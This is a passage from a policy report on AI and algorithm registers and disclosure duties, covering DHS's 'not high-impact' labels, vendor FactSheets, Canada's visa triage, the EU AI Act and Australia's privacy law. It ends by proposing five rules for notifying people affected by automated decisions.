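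Impact assessments should fill some of these gaps, because they record who a system could harm and what the operator did about it, but few are public. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools in Canada had a published government assessment. In the Netherlands, Nieuwenhuizen found a fundamental rights assessment in 5% of entries. Some systems without an assessment may not have needed one, but readers can't tell which.

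In Germany, Peljto and colleagues turned Lorenz's proposal into a checklist and applied it to MaKI and to Plattform Lernende Systeme, which mostly presents research and industry projects. MaKI has a field for data protection assessments, but it was empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation. Neither platform lets people comment on an individual entry or report a problem with it. Because the checklist treats a missing logo and a missing rights assessment as equal gaps, we learn little from a platform's overall score and more from the empty data protection fields.

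#### What suppliers won't or can't tell

Sometimes an authority can't write a better register entry because its supplier never gave it the facts. A coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to complete a 23-question form called the FactSheet. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms from one to three on how much they disclosed, and interviewed 19 vendors and officials.

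Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in "internal testing" but did not describe the test.

The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, which gives vendors a reason to treat them as advertisements. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried about lawsuits and about competitors reading their answers. Not every official wanted technical detail, and one said all that mattered was how the product solved the problem.

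Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better for starting a conversation than as an assessment. A government could also ask for test results in confidence before signing a contract, when it has the most bargaining power, and then publish a summary. The public would still know less than the government, but the government could answer a question from a councillor or a court.

### The label that decides how much DHS must do

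Under a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, a federal AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Some uses, including many in law enforcement, count as high-impact unless the agency decides they aren't. An agency must test a high-impact system, assess and monitor its effects, train its staff, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

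DHS made heavy use of this exception. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, the department labelled 55 of its 238 uses high-impact and 134 not high-impact. It labelled the other 49 "presumed high-impact but determined not".

One of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argues that ELITE produces only standardised addresses, which "do not serve as a principal basis for decisions". Critics reply that ICE uses those addresses to choose where to raid. DHS made a similar argument about its border surveillance towers, whose software picks out objects that are probably people and notifies agents. DHS says the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

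Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. The objection is persuasive. The memo refers to "a" principal basis, which allows for more than one. An agent's own look at the picture may be a basis for stopping someone, but the agent looks because the software flagged it.

Froude's broader argument, that people can't disregard an output once they have seen it, goes too far because it would make nearly every tool that staff consult high-impact. A more practical test is how often staff would have reached the same person without the tool. The EU's highest court took a comparable approach to credit scores when it asked whether the lender "draws strongly" on them.

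The label also affects how much the public can read about a system. In July 2026 CBP decided that an identity-checking app for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and erased the risk information it had published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the requirements, although the reader had been operating since September 2025. ICE also removed the reader's risk information. DHS, by contrast, raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

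Even the high-impact label didn't guarantee safeguards. In January 2026 officers were already using Mobile Fortify, but ICE had not finished an impact assessment or set up a way to appeal. The register entry was still useful because it let anyone see that these safeguards were missing.

An AI inventory can pass an audit and still frustrate its readers. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February 2026 that the January edition of the DHS inventory contained the required information. But the edition gave little detail about how well the immigration enforcement tools performed. In October, after DHS had made its July changes, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's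 own minimal standards.

The requirements may weaken further. An updated DHS policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on particular uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

### What visa applicants could work out

Canada's immigration department published much more than a register entry about the software that sorts temporary visa applications. It released a long impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. Das and colleagues compared these documents with what applicants told one another on Reddit.

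According to the assessment, the software sorts applications by complexity and can determine on its own that a routine applicant is eligible. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on every one. They don't see the software's rules or analysis, to keep these from influencing their decisions. The reviewers praised the choice of a decision tree because people can follow its steps. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

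The department did not explain the model to applicants, although it was able to. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk require a written explanation. The assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit communities in September 2025 and used software to group them by topic. Three groups, making up about 5% of the posts, concerned temporary visas. One poster said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of his finances. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover, and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?"

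| What an applicant might ask | What the documents tell her | What people on Reddit could do |
|---|---|---|
| Did software refuse me? | No, an officer did | Little, unless they found the assessment |
| Why is my application slow? | Complex applications take another route, but the criteria are unclear | Compare waiting times |
| Does my nationality or a US visa matter? | Very little | Guess from other people's results |
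| How much money is enough? | Nothing | Swap advice about bank balances and documents |

The posts are limited evidence about the algorithm. If the assessment is accurate, an officer refused the man with the layover, and his letter could have been just as vague if no algorithm had been used. Posters also rarely discussed the software. Their confusion about refusals comes mostly from the refusal letters, and a better register entry wouldn't solve it.

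The software affects waiting times more directly. One poster wanted her parents to come and help before her baby was due in November, and others had job offers that would expire. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because it only approves applications. But if routine applications move faster, an applicant whose file the software classifies as complex may wait longer without knowing why. The officer can't explain the delay, because officers don't know the software's rules either.

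### The EU database will have a closed section

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, including many that governments use to assess people for benefits. But systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access.

A closed section is better than no record. An inspector could use it to find a police system that nobody had complained about, much as American regulators found a faulty order type inside a dark pool. But a suspect, an asylum seeker or a lawyer looking for similar cases would learn nothing from it. Border and immigration agencies in Canada and the United States publicly list at least some of their systems, so it is hard to justify keeping the existence of every such system secret.

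Peljto and colleagues found no working database in February 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. Until then, Europeans depend mainly on national and city registers.

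### Which failures can a register cure?

Late register entries are the easiest problem to fix. A government can forbid its staff to use a system until the system's entry is public, and anyone can then compare the entry's date with the date the system was first used.

A register can't fix its own omissions, because operators decide what to list. It took a lawsuit to reveal the gap at ICE. An auditor could compare the register with contracts and budgets, but that would miss tools like the facial recognition alerts that New Orleans police got free and without a contract, so the auditor would also have to ask staff what they use. Defining the systems that must be listed to include simple formulas and spreadsheets would leave operators less room to argue that a system doesn't belong.

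A government can partly fix thin register entries by requiring test results, the supplier's name and a contact for complaints, and by making officials explain any blank field. But an entry about a whole system can't replace notifying each person the system affects.

A register can be useful even when few members of the public read it. Nieuwenhuizen found that the entries were of limited use to Dutch watchdogs, but that writing them made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and lawful. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Specialists can also notice what a single applicant would miss. FedScoop and the experts it interviewed noticed the erased safeguards at DHS by comparing the July inventory with January's. Lorenz's proposal for Germany would make such comparisons easier by dating and storing every change to an entry.

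## Which rules for announcing AI involvement does the evidence support?

A register can tell the public that a system exists. It can't tell a woman that the system picked her, preserve the evidence she needs or reopen a decision after the deadline to appeal. The digital rights group behind EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) likewise treats transparency as only the start of limiting harm, and also asks for due process and impact assessments. The cases point to five rules:

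1. Operators announce consequential systems before using them, to a body that can refuse.
2. They tell the person affected when they make the decision, and explain how to challenge it.
3. They keep the system's versions, inputs and outcomes long enough for a later review.
4. Appeal deadlines start when the person could have known that the system played a part.
5. When a hidden system comes to light, its operator traces and notifies the people it has already affected, even if the system is no longer in use.

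A system is consequential if it can cost someone money, liberty, work or an important service, or expose them to an intrusive investigation.

### Rule 1: announce before use, to a body that can refuse

An announcement seems to achieve most when it goes to someone with the power to stop the system. The bodies that objected to Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and San Diego's streetlight cameras could only advise, and both cities went ahead anyway. Amsterdam's model ended when the politician in charge stopped it, and live facial recognition alerts to New Orleans police stayed off after the council failed to vote on them. This evidence comes from a few cities, some of which had just been through a scandal.

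American surveillance approval laws already contain this rule. The EU's AI Act has three partial versions, which apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people for benefits, credit or jobs. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets them out:

- Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but the Act doesn't require their consent.
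- A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database.
- Police who use facial recognition on recorded images to search for a particular suspect must ask a court or a similar authority for permission, in advance or within 48 hours. If it refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data.

Only the police rule lets anyone refuse a particular use, and it has a large exception. Police don't need permission to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception would probably cover many of the searches that American officers left out of their reports.

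The main argument against prior approval is delay. A council vote can take months, and police looking for a kidnapper can't wait that long. The 48-hour limit is a good answer, because police can act first but lose the data if they can't justify the search. San Diego's emergency clause was weaker, since police used it to install cameras for a festival known about in advance. A council can also approve a type of use once instead of considering every search.

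This rule fits public bodies better than companies, which have no council to ask. Requiring Instacart to get permission for every price test would be excessive. A confidential filing with a regulator that can inspect and stop a system would be more proportionate, though the dark pool cases show that such filings work only if companies file honestly.

### Rule 2: tell the person when it matters

People can't contest a computer's role in a decision if they don't know a computer was involved. In Miami, few of the people arrested after facial recognition searches had learned of the searches. An American who is refused a loan gets an adverse action notice while she can still dispute a mistake. Austria's social affairs ministry writes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

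English courts have sometimes penalised secrecy heavily. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe a case in which the Legal Aid Agency used a "calculator" to set the fees it offered for a man's criminal defence, and refused to disclose it. The High Court called the refusal "untenable" and ruled the offer invalid. But the man could only bring this case because he knew the calculator existed, so public bodies have to give notice without being asked.

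Existing laws require several kinds of notice, but none of those below fully contains the rule:

| Law | Who receives the information | Start date | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | 2 December 2027 | Many systems already in use |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who meet a chatbot, certain biometric systems, deepfakes or some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 | Scoring in the background |
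| AI Act, Article 86 | People who ask about AI's role in a decision that seriously affected them | 2 August 2026 on paper | People who don't know to ask |
| GDPR | People facing fully automated decisions with serious effects | May 2018 | Decisions in which a human plays a real part |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 | No individual notice |

#### The EU's duties leave out systems already running

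Article 26 comes closest to rule 2, because it covers software that only assists a human decision. It requires the operator to inform people that they are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system. It doesn't specify when to inform them or require directions for challenging the result. For law enforcement, a separate directive on police data applies. It requires general information about how police use personal data, but lets countries delay or withhold more specific information to protect investigations.

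The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed Article 26 and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and policing. It also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 before this Act requires it to tell anyone, while a private lender in the same position would have no final deadline.

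This should be reversed, because notice is most overdue for systems that people have lived with unknowingly for years. Operators may need time to rebuild an old model, but adding a sentence to a letter to disclose its use doesn't take years.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act already applies, and national authorities can fine companies that break it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The company that supplies a chatbot must make sure people know from the first interaction that they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. Organisations must also tell people when they use software to read their emotions or sort them into groups by biometric features. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no person has properly reviewed.

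Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot does not cover systems that operate solely in the background, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For example, a benefits office must tell a claimant that its chat assistant is a machine, but Article 50 does not require it to tell her about the model that scored her claim. The duty on biometric systems has an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, according to *AI Transparency*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

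Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but not this article, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that it may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR.

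The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people if it will make fully automated decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects, and to give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. The organisation must do this when it collects their data, or normally within a month if the data comes from elsewhere. Countries can restrict these duties to protect, among other things, criminal investigations, taxation and social security. The information usually appears in a privacy notice that the person saw long before the decision, if at all. An organisation can also avoid the duty by giving a human real influence over the result, although the EU's highest court has made this harder for credit scores.

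#### Australia's duty is wide but weak

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller organisations must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the national privacy regulator, explains that the duty applies if:

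- the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse; and
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The policy must list the kinds of information used, the kinds of decisions that software makes alone and the kinds it helps people make. This is better than the European law in two ways. First, "computer program" includes fixed rules and spreadsheets, so an agency can't avoid the duty by arguing that its formula isn't AI. Second, OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) makes clear that the duty covers every decision made from the start date, even by an old system.

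But the law does not give people individual notice, an explanation on request or a right to contest the decision, and it lets organisations leave out commercially confidential information. Western Australia's own law, in force since July 2026, requires the state bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain the system on request and let people ask for a human to intervene.

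Robodebt shows how little a privacy policy can do. The welfare office could have written that it used software and tax records to calculate debts, but newspapers were already reporting that. The policy would not have mentioned the legal advice against the method. Compliance may also be poor. In October 2025, OAIC looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so under the existing freedom-of-information rules. Two more were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, and OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 were.

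### What can an operator keep secret?

Operators usually object to disclosure in general, but many of their reasons apply only to particular details. Consider this notice in a letter about a benefit check:

> A computer model helped select your claim, using your work and housing history. A caseworker will decide the result. You can see and correct the information we used, and ask for a review until 3 March.

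It gives the claimant enough to act on, and nothing about the model's weights or the score that triggers a check.

Fraudsters already expect checks, and they don't learn how to avoid one from knowing that a model helps choose whom to check. The list of inputs may help them a little, so an agency could name only a broad category when the exact variable is easy to fake. It should still show inspectors the full list. The French family benefits fund eventually published its current formula, including the weights, after years of saying that claimants might exploit it.

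The same separation protects suppliers' trade secrets from competitors, but it doesn't settle what the person affected may see. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe a case in which a drug company wanted a working copy of the model that England's health spending adviser had used to assess its products. The Court of Appeal held that refusing the copy was unfair, and rejected arguments about confidentiality and cost. In another case the same court required a London council to explain the mathematical tool used to set a woman's care budget. The court accepted that giving reasons would be a burden, but said "it is what simple fairness requires".

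Harm to investigations is a better reason for silence. A police force can announce that it uses facial recognition without endangering any case, but notifying a suspect who is under surveillance could ruin the investigation. Police could avoid this by delaying the notice until they charge the suspect or close the case, and asking a judge for any longer delay. A defendant would then get the information before trial, as New Jersey's highest court required in *State v. Miles*.

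Withholding details doesn't prevent the loss of trust, because merely mentioning AI can cause it. A compulsory rule, if enforced, at least removes the option of hiding AI use, which was attractive to operators when the chance of exposure was below D/E. Operators of good systems can publish their error rates with the announcement, although the experiments give little reason to expect most readers to weigh them carefully. A real drawback of rule 2 is that some useful systems will lose support they deserve, but letting operators decide which systems to disclose would protect bad systems too.

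It also does nothing about notices that nobody reads. Where the notice appears matters much more. Few people read a privacy policy, but a person who has just lost her benefits has a strong reason to read the letter telling her so. Even if she just puts it in a drawer, a lawyer can find it later.

The last objection is that a notice requirement could cover trivial software. If a law required a notice for every spreadsheet, people would overlook the important notices, and staff would soon paste the same sentence into every letter. The law therefore needs a threshold for which software requires a notice.

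### When is individual notice due?

A person should get individual notice if all three of these are true:

1. Software produced a score, ranking, match or recommendation about her.
2. The decision could cost her something serious, or lead to an intrusive check.
3. The operator can't show that its staff would nearly always have reached the same result without the software.

The third condition puts the burden of proof on the operator because the operator holds the evidence. The operator could have staff handle a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output, then compare the results with those from other cases. The French fund's score would probably meet the condition easily, since inspectors checked households with higher scores far more often.

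Australia's regulator draws a similar line between two uses of Excel. It treats a formula that ranks callers to a domestic violence hotline, so that staff know whom to answer first, as a key factor in a decision, but not a formula that works out someone's age from a date of birth. The hotline example also shows that notice has to fit the setting. A frightened caller shouldn't have to listen to a notice about the formula, so the service could explain its ranking on its website and tell callers afterwards if they ask.

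The EU uses a different test to decide which systems are exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exempt software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills, but not software that chooses the required skills or rates applicants. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

One of the draft's exemptions is too generous. In the example, an invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online exam and asks an AI system to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The draft exempts the system because it only improves on something a human has already done. But if the invigilator starts a formal investigation because of the system's report, the student needs to know about the system as much as if it had flagged her first.

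The threshold is meant to apply whether or not a human makes the final decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a spam filter as an example of full automation, and a bank employee who consults a credit assessment as an example of partial automation. A rule that covered only full automation would therefore apply to the spam filter but not to the loan decision. He also warns that people may rubber-stamp a computer's advice because they lack the time or skill to question it, or want to avoid responsibility.

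| | Serious consequence? | Does the software change the result? | What notice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter on a private inbox | Rarely | Yes | None |
| Welfare fraud score | Yes, an investigation | Yes | A letter to everyone investigated, and a public announcement for everyone scored |
| Live police face scan | Yes, a stop or arrest | Yes | Signs for passers-by, and individual notice after any stop or arrest |

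**The spam filter** doesn't meet the second condition, and the recipient can look in her junk folder anyway. But if a benefits office uses the same software and it filters out an emailed appeal, someone could lose her income. The office could send automatic receipts, so that people know when an appeal hasn't arrived, or have staff check the junk folder.

**The fraud score** shows that giving notice can take little extra work. Sweden's benefits agency had to contact the parents its model flagged anyway, so it could have added a few sentences to what it sent them. European law may not cover such a score. The high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, and an agency could argue that it only uses its model to choose whom to check. If the model is a logistic regression, the agency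 could also argue that the model isn't AI.

**The live face scan** is the hardest case, because police can't notify everyone who walks down Bourbon Street individually, and shouldn't identify them all to try. Passers-by can reasonably expect only signs and a public announcement. But when an alert leads officers to stop someone, they should tell that person about it then, or as soon as it is safe, even if the software was wrong and they release the person within a minute. Police can tell people they were on a watch list once the search for them ends. In the EU, police have needed prior authorisation for live scans in public since February 2025, and may use them only for a few serious purposes. Article 50's biometric notice duty doesn't cover these scans, because it applies to systems that sort people into categories, whereas watch-list scans identify individuals.

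### Rule 3: keep versions, inputs and outcomes

Reviewers need to know which version of the system scored a person, what information it used and what happened next. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year, UBS lost track of some orders, and New Orleans police said they had no records of using facial recognition. Maxwell and Tomlinson list poor record-keeping among the reasons British government systems stay opaque, so some operators couldn't disclose much even if they wanted to.

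Article 26 of the AI Act requires operators to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control the logs and no other law provides otherwise. That is far too short for a system the public doesn't know about. Rotterdam's model ran for 51 months before its existence became public. If the city had scored people at a steady rate and kept only the last six months of logs, it would have had logs for about 12% of the scores at that point. The logs also may not record whether an investigator later cleared the person.

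The amendment allows the EU's AI Office to order the companies it supervises to preserve data and documents. This is useful once an inquiry has started, but it can't recover what a company deleted before then.

Keeping every record harms people's privacy. An archive of five years of welfare investigations would hold intimate facts about thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and officials might find new uses for it. The operator can limit the danger by storing the exact inputs and the result, with no other personal details, in an archive that only reviewers may open. It can then delete each person's record soon after their time to appeal runs out. For live face scans, it can immediately delete the data of everyone who produced no alert and keep only the totals.

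If an authority refuses permission for a search, the AI Act requires police to delete the data. This protects the person they searched for, but it could destroy evidence that the search was unlawful. The Act also requires police to document each search in the case file. That record should survive the deletion and show whom they searched for and why the authority refused.

### Rule 4: start the clock when the person could have known

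Michigan's courts chose two starting points for the six-month deadline, and neither depended on when people could have learned that the accusations against them came from software. If a deadline runs from the decision, the longer an operator stays silent, the more protection it has from claims.

Other areas of law already have fairer deadlines for suing. In England, if a defendant deliberately conceals a fact that a claimant needs, the claimant's time to sue starts only when she discovers the fact or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. German civil law generally gives people three years from the end of the year in which they learned the essential facts or should have, and bars most claims after ten years even if they never learned them. The German approach suits hidden software better because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hide it. Rotterdam had no complete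 list of its own algorithms, so a resident might never have been able to prove that the city hid one deliberately.

Under the AI Act's amendment, the AI Office loses its power to penalise an infringement five years after it happened or, if it continued, five years after it ended. If a company broke the rules with a hidden system until 2029, the AI Office could no longer penalise it in 2034, even if nobody had found out before then.

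Public bodies can fairly reply that they need decisions to become final. Witnesses forget, staff leave, and an agency can't plan a budget if any decision from the past 20 years might be reopened. An outer limit of ten years would limit this problem. More usefully, an operator could start the ordinary deadline by sending the notice that rule 2 requires, which would give operators a selfish reason to disclose their use of AI. A claimant who received the notice in March might have until June to appeal, while one who never received it could still appeal years later.

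The time limit for challenging a decision shouldn't start when the system is listed in a register, because people can't learn from the entry that the system scored them. It shouldn't start when a newspaper reports on the system either, unless the story has enough detail for them to recognise their own cases.

### Rule 5: find the people already affected

Michigan's unemployment agency provides the best evidence for this rule, because it reviewed its own files and repaid people without requiring them to find out first what had gone wrong. By contrast, Sweden's data protection authority ordered no remedy for the parents the abandoned model had flagged, and Miami's prosecutors would not commit to reviewing old arrests.

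No law described here fully requires operators to tell people that an AI system has harmed them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an operator that finds a serious incident must alert the supplier and the authorities, and one that suspects a serious risk must suspend the system. The article doesn't require the operator to tell the people already harmed. The GDPR's rules on data breaches are a better template. If a leak creates a high risk for people, the organisation generally has to tell them directly, or make a public announcement if contacting each one would take disproportionate effort. Oddly, a Swedish parent could expect a letter if the agency leaked her file, but not if a discriminatory model had used it against her.

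Tracing people takes work, and a letter about an old investigation can upset someone who had moved on, and may alarm people whom the system treated correctly. The operator can reduce both problems by starting with those who lost money, liberty or a service, and rechecking their cases itself before writing to them. People who were investigated and cleared need only a short explanation and a way to see their file. The numbers are often manageable. If 2017 was a typical year, Sweden's model flagged about 60,000 parents over 12 years, which is about 6% of the number of applications the agency handled in 2017 alone.

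Withdrawing a system shouldn't end this duty. The amendment lets the AI Office close a case if a company makes binding commitments. If those commitments cover only future conduct, the Swedish outcome could happen again. The AI Office could refuse to close a case until the company commits to contacting the people it has already affected.

Prompt disclosure also matters, because delay can make harm harder to remedy. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that sorted applicants in the 1980s with a program based on its own past admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. After an official inquiry, the school tried to contact people it might have wrongly rejected, and offered places to three of them. By then, many of the others had presumably chosen different careers.
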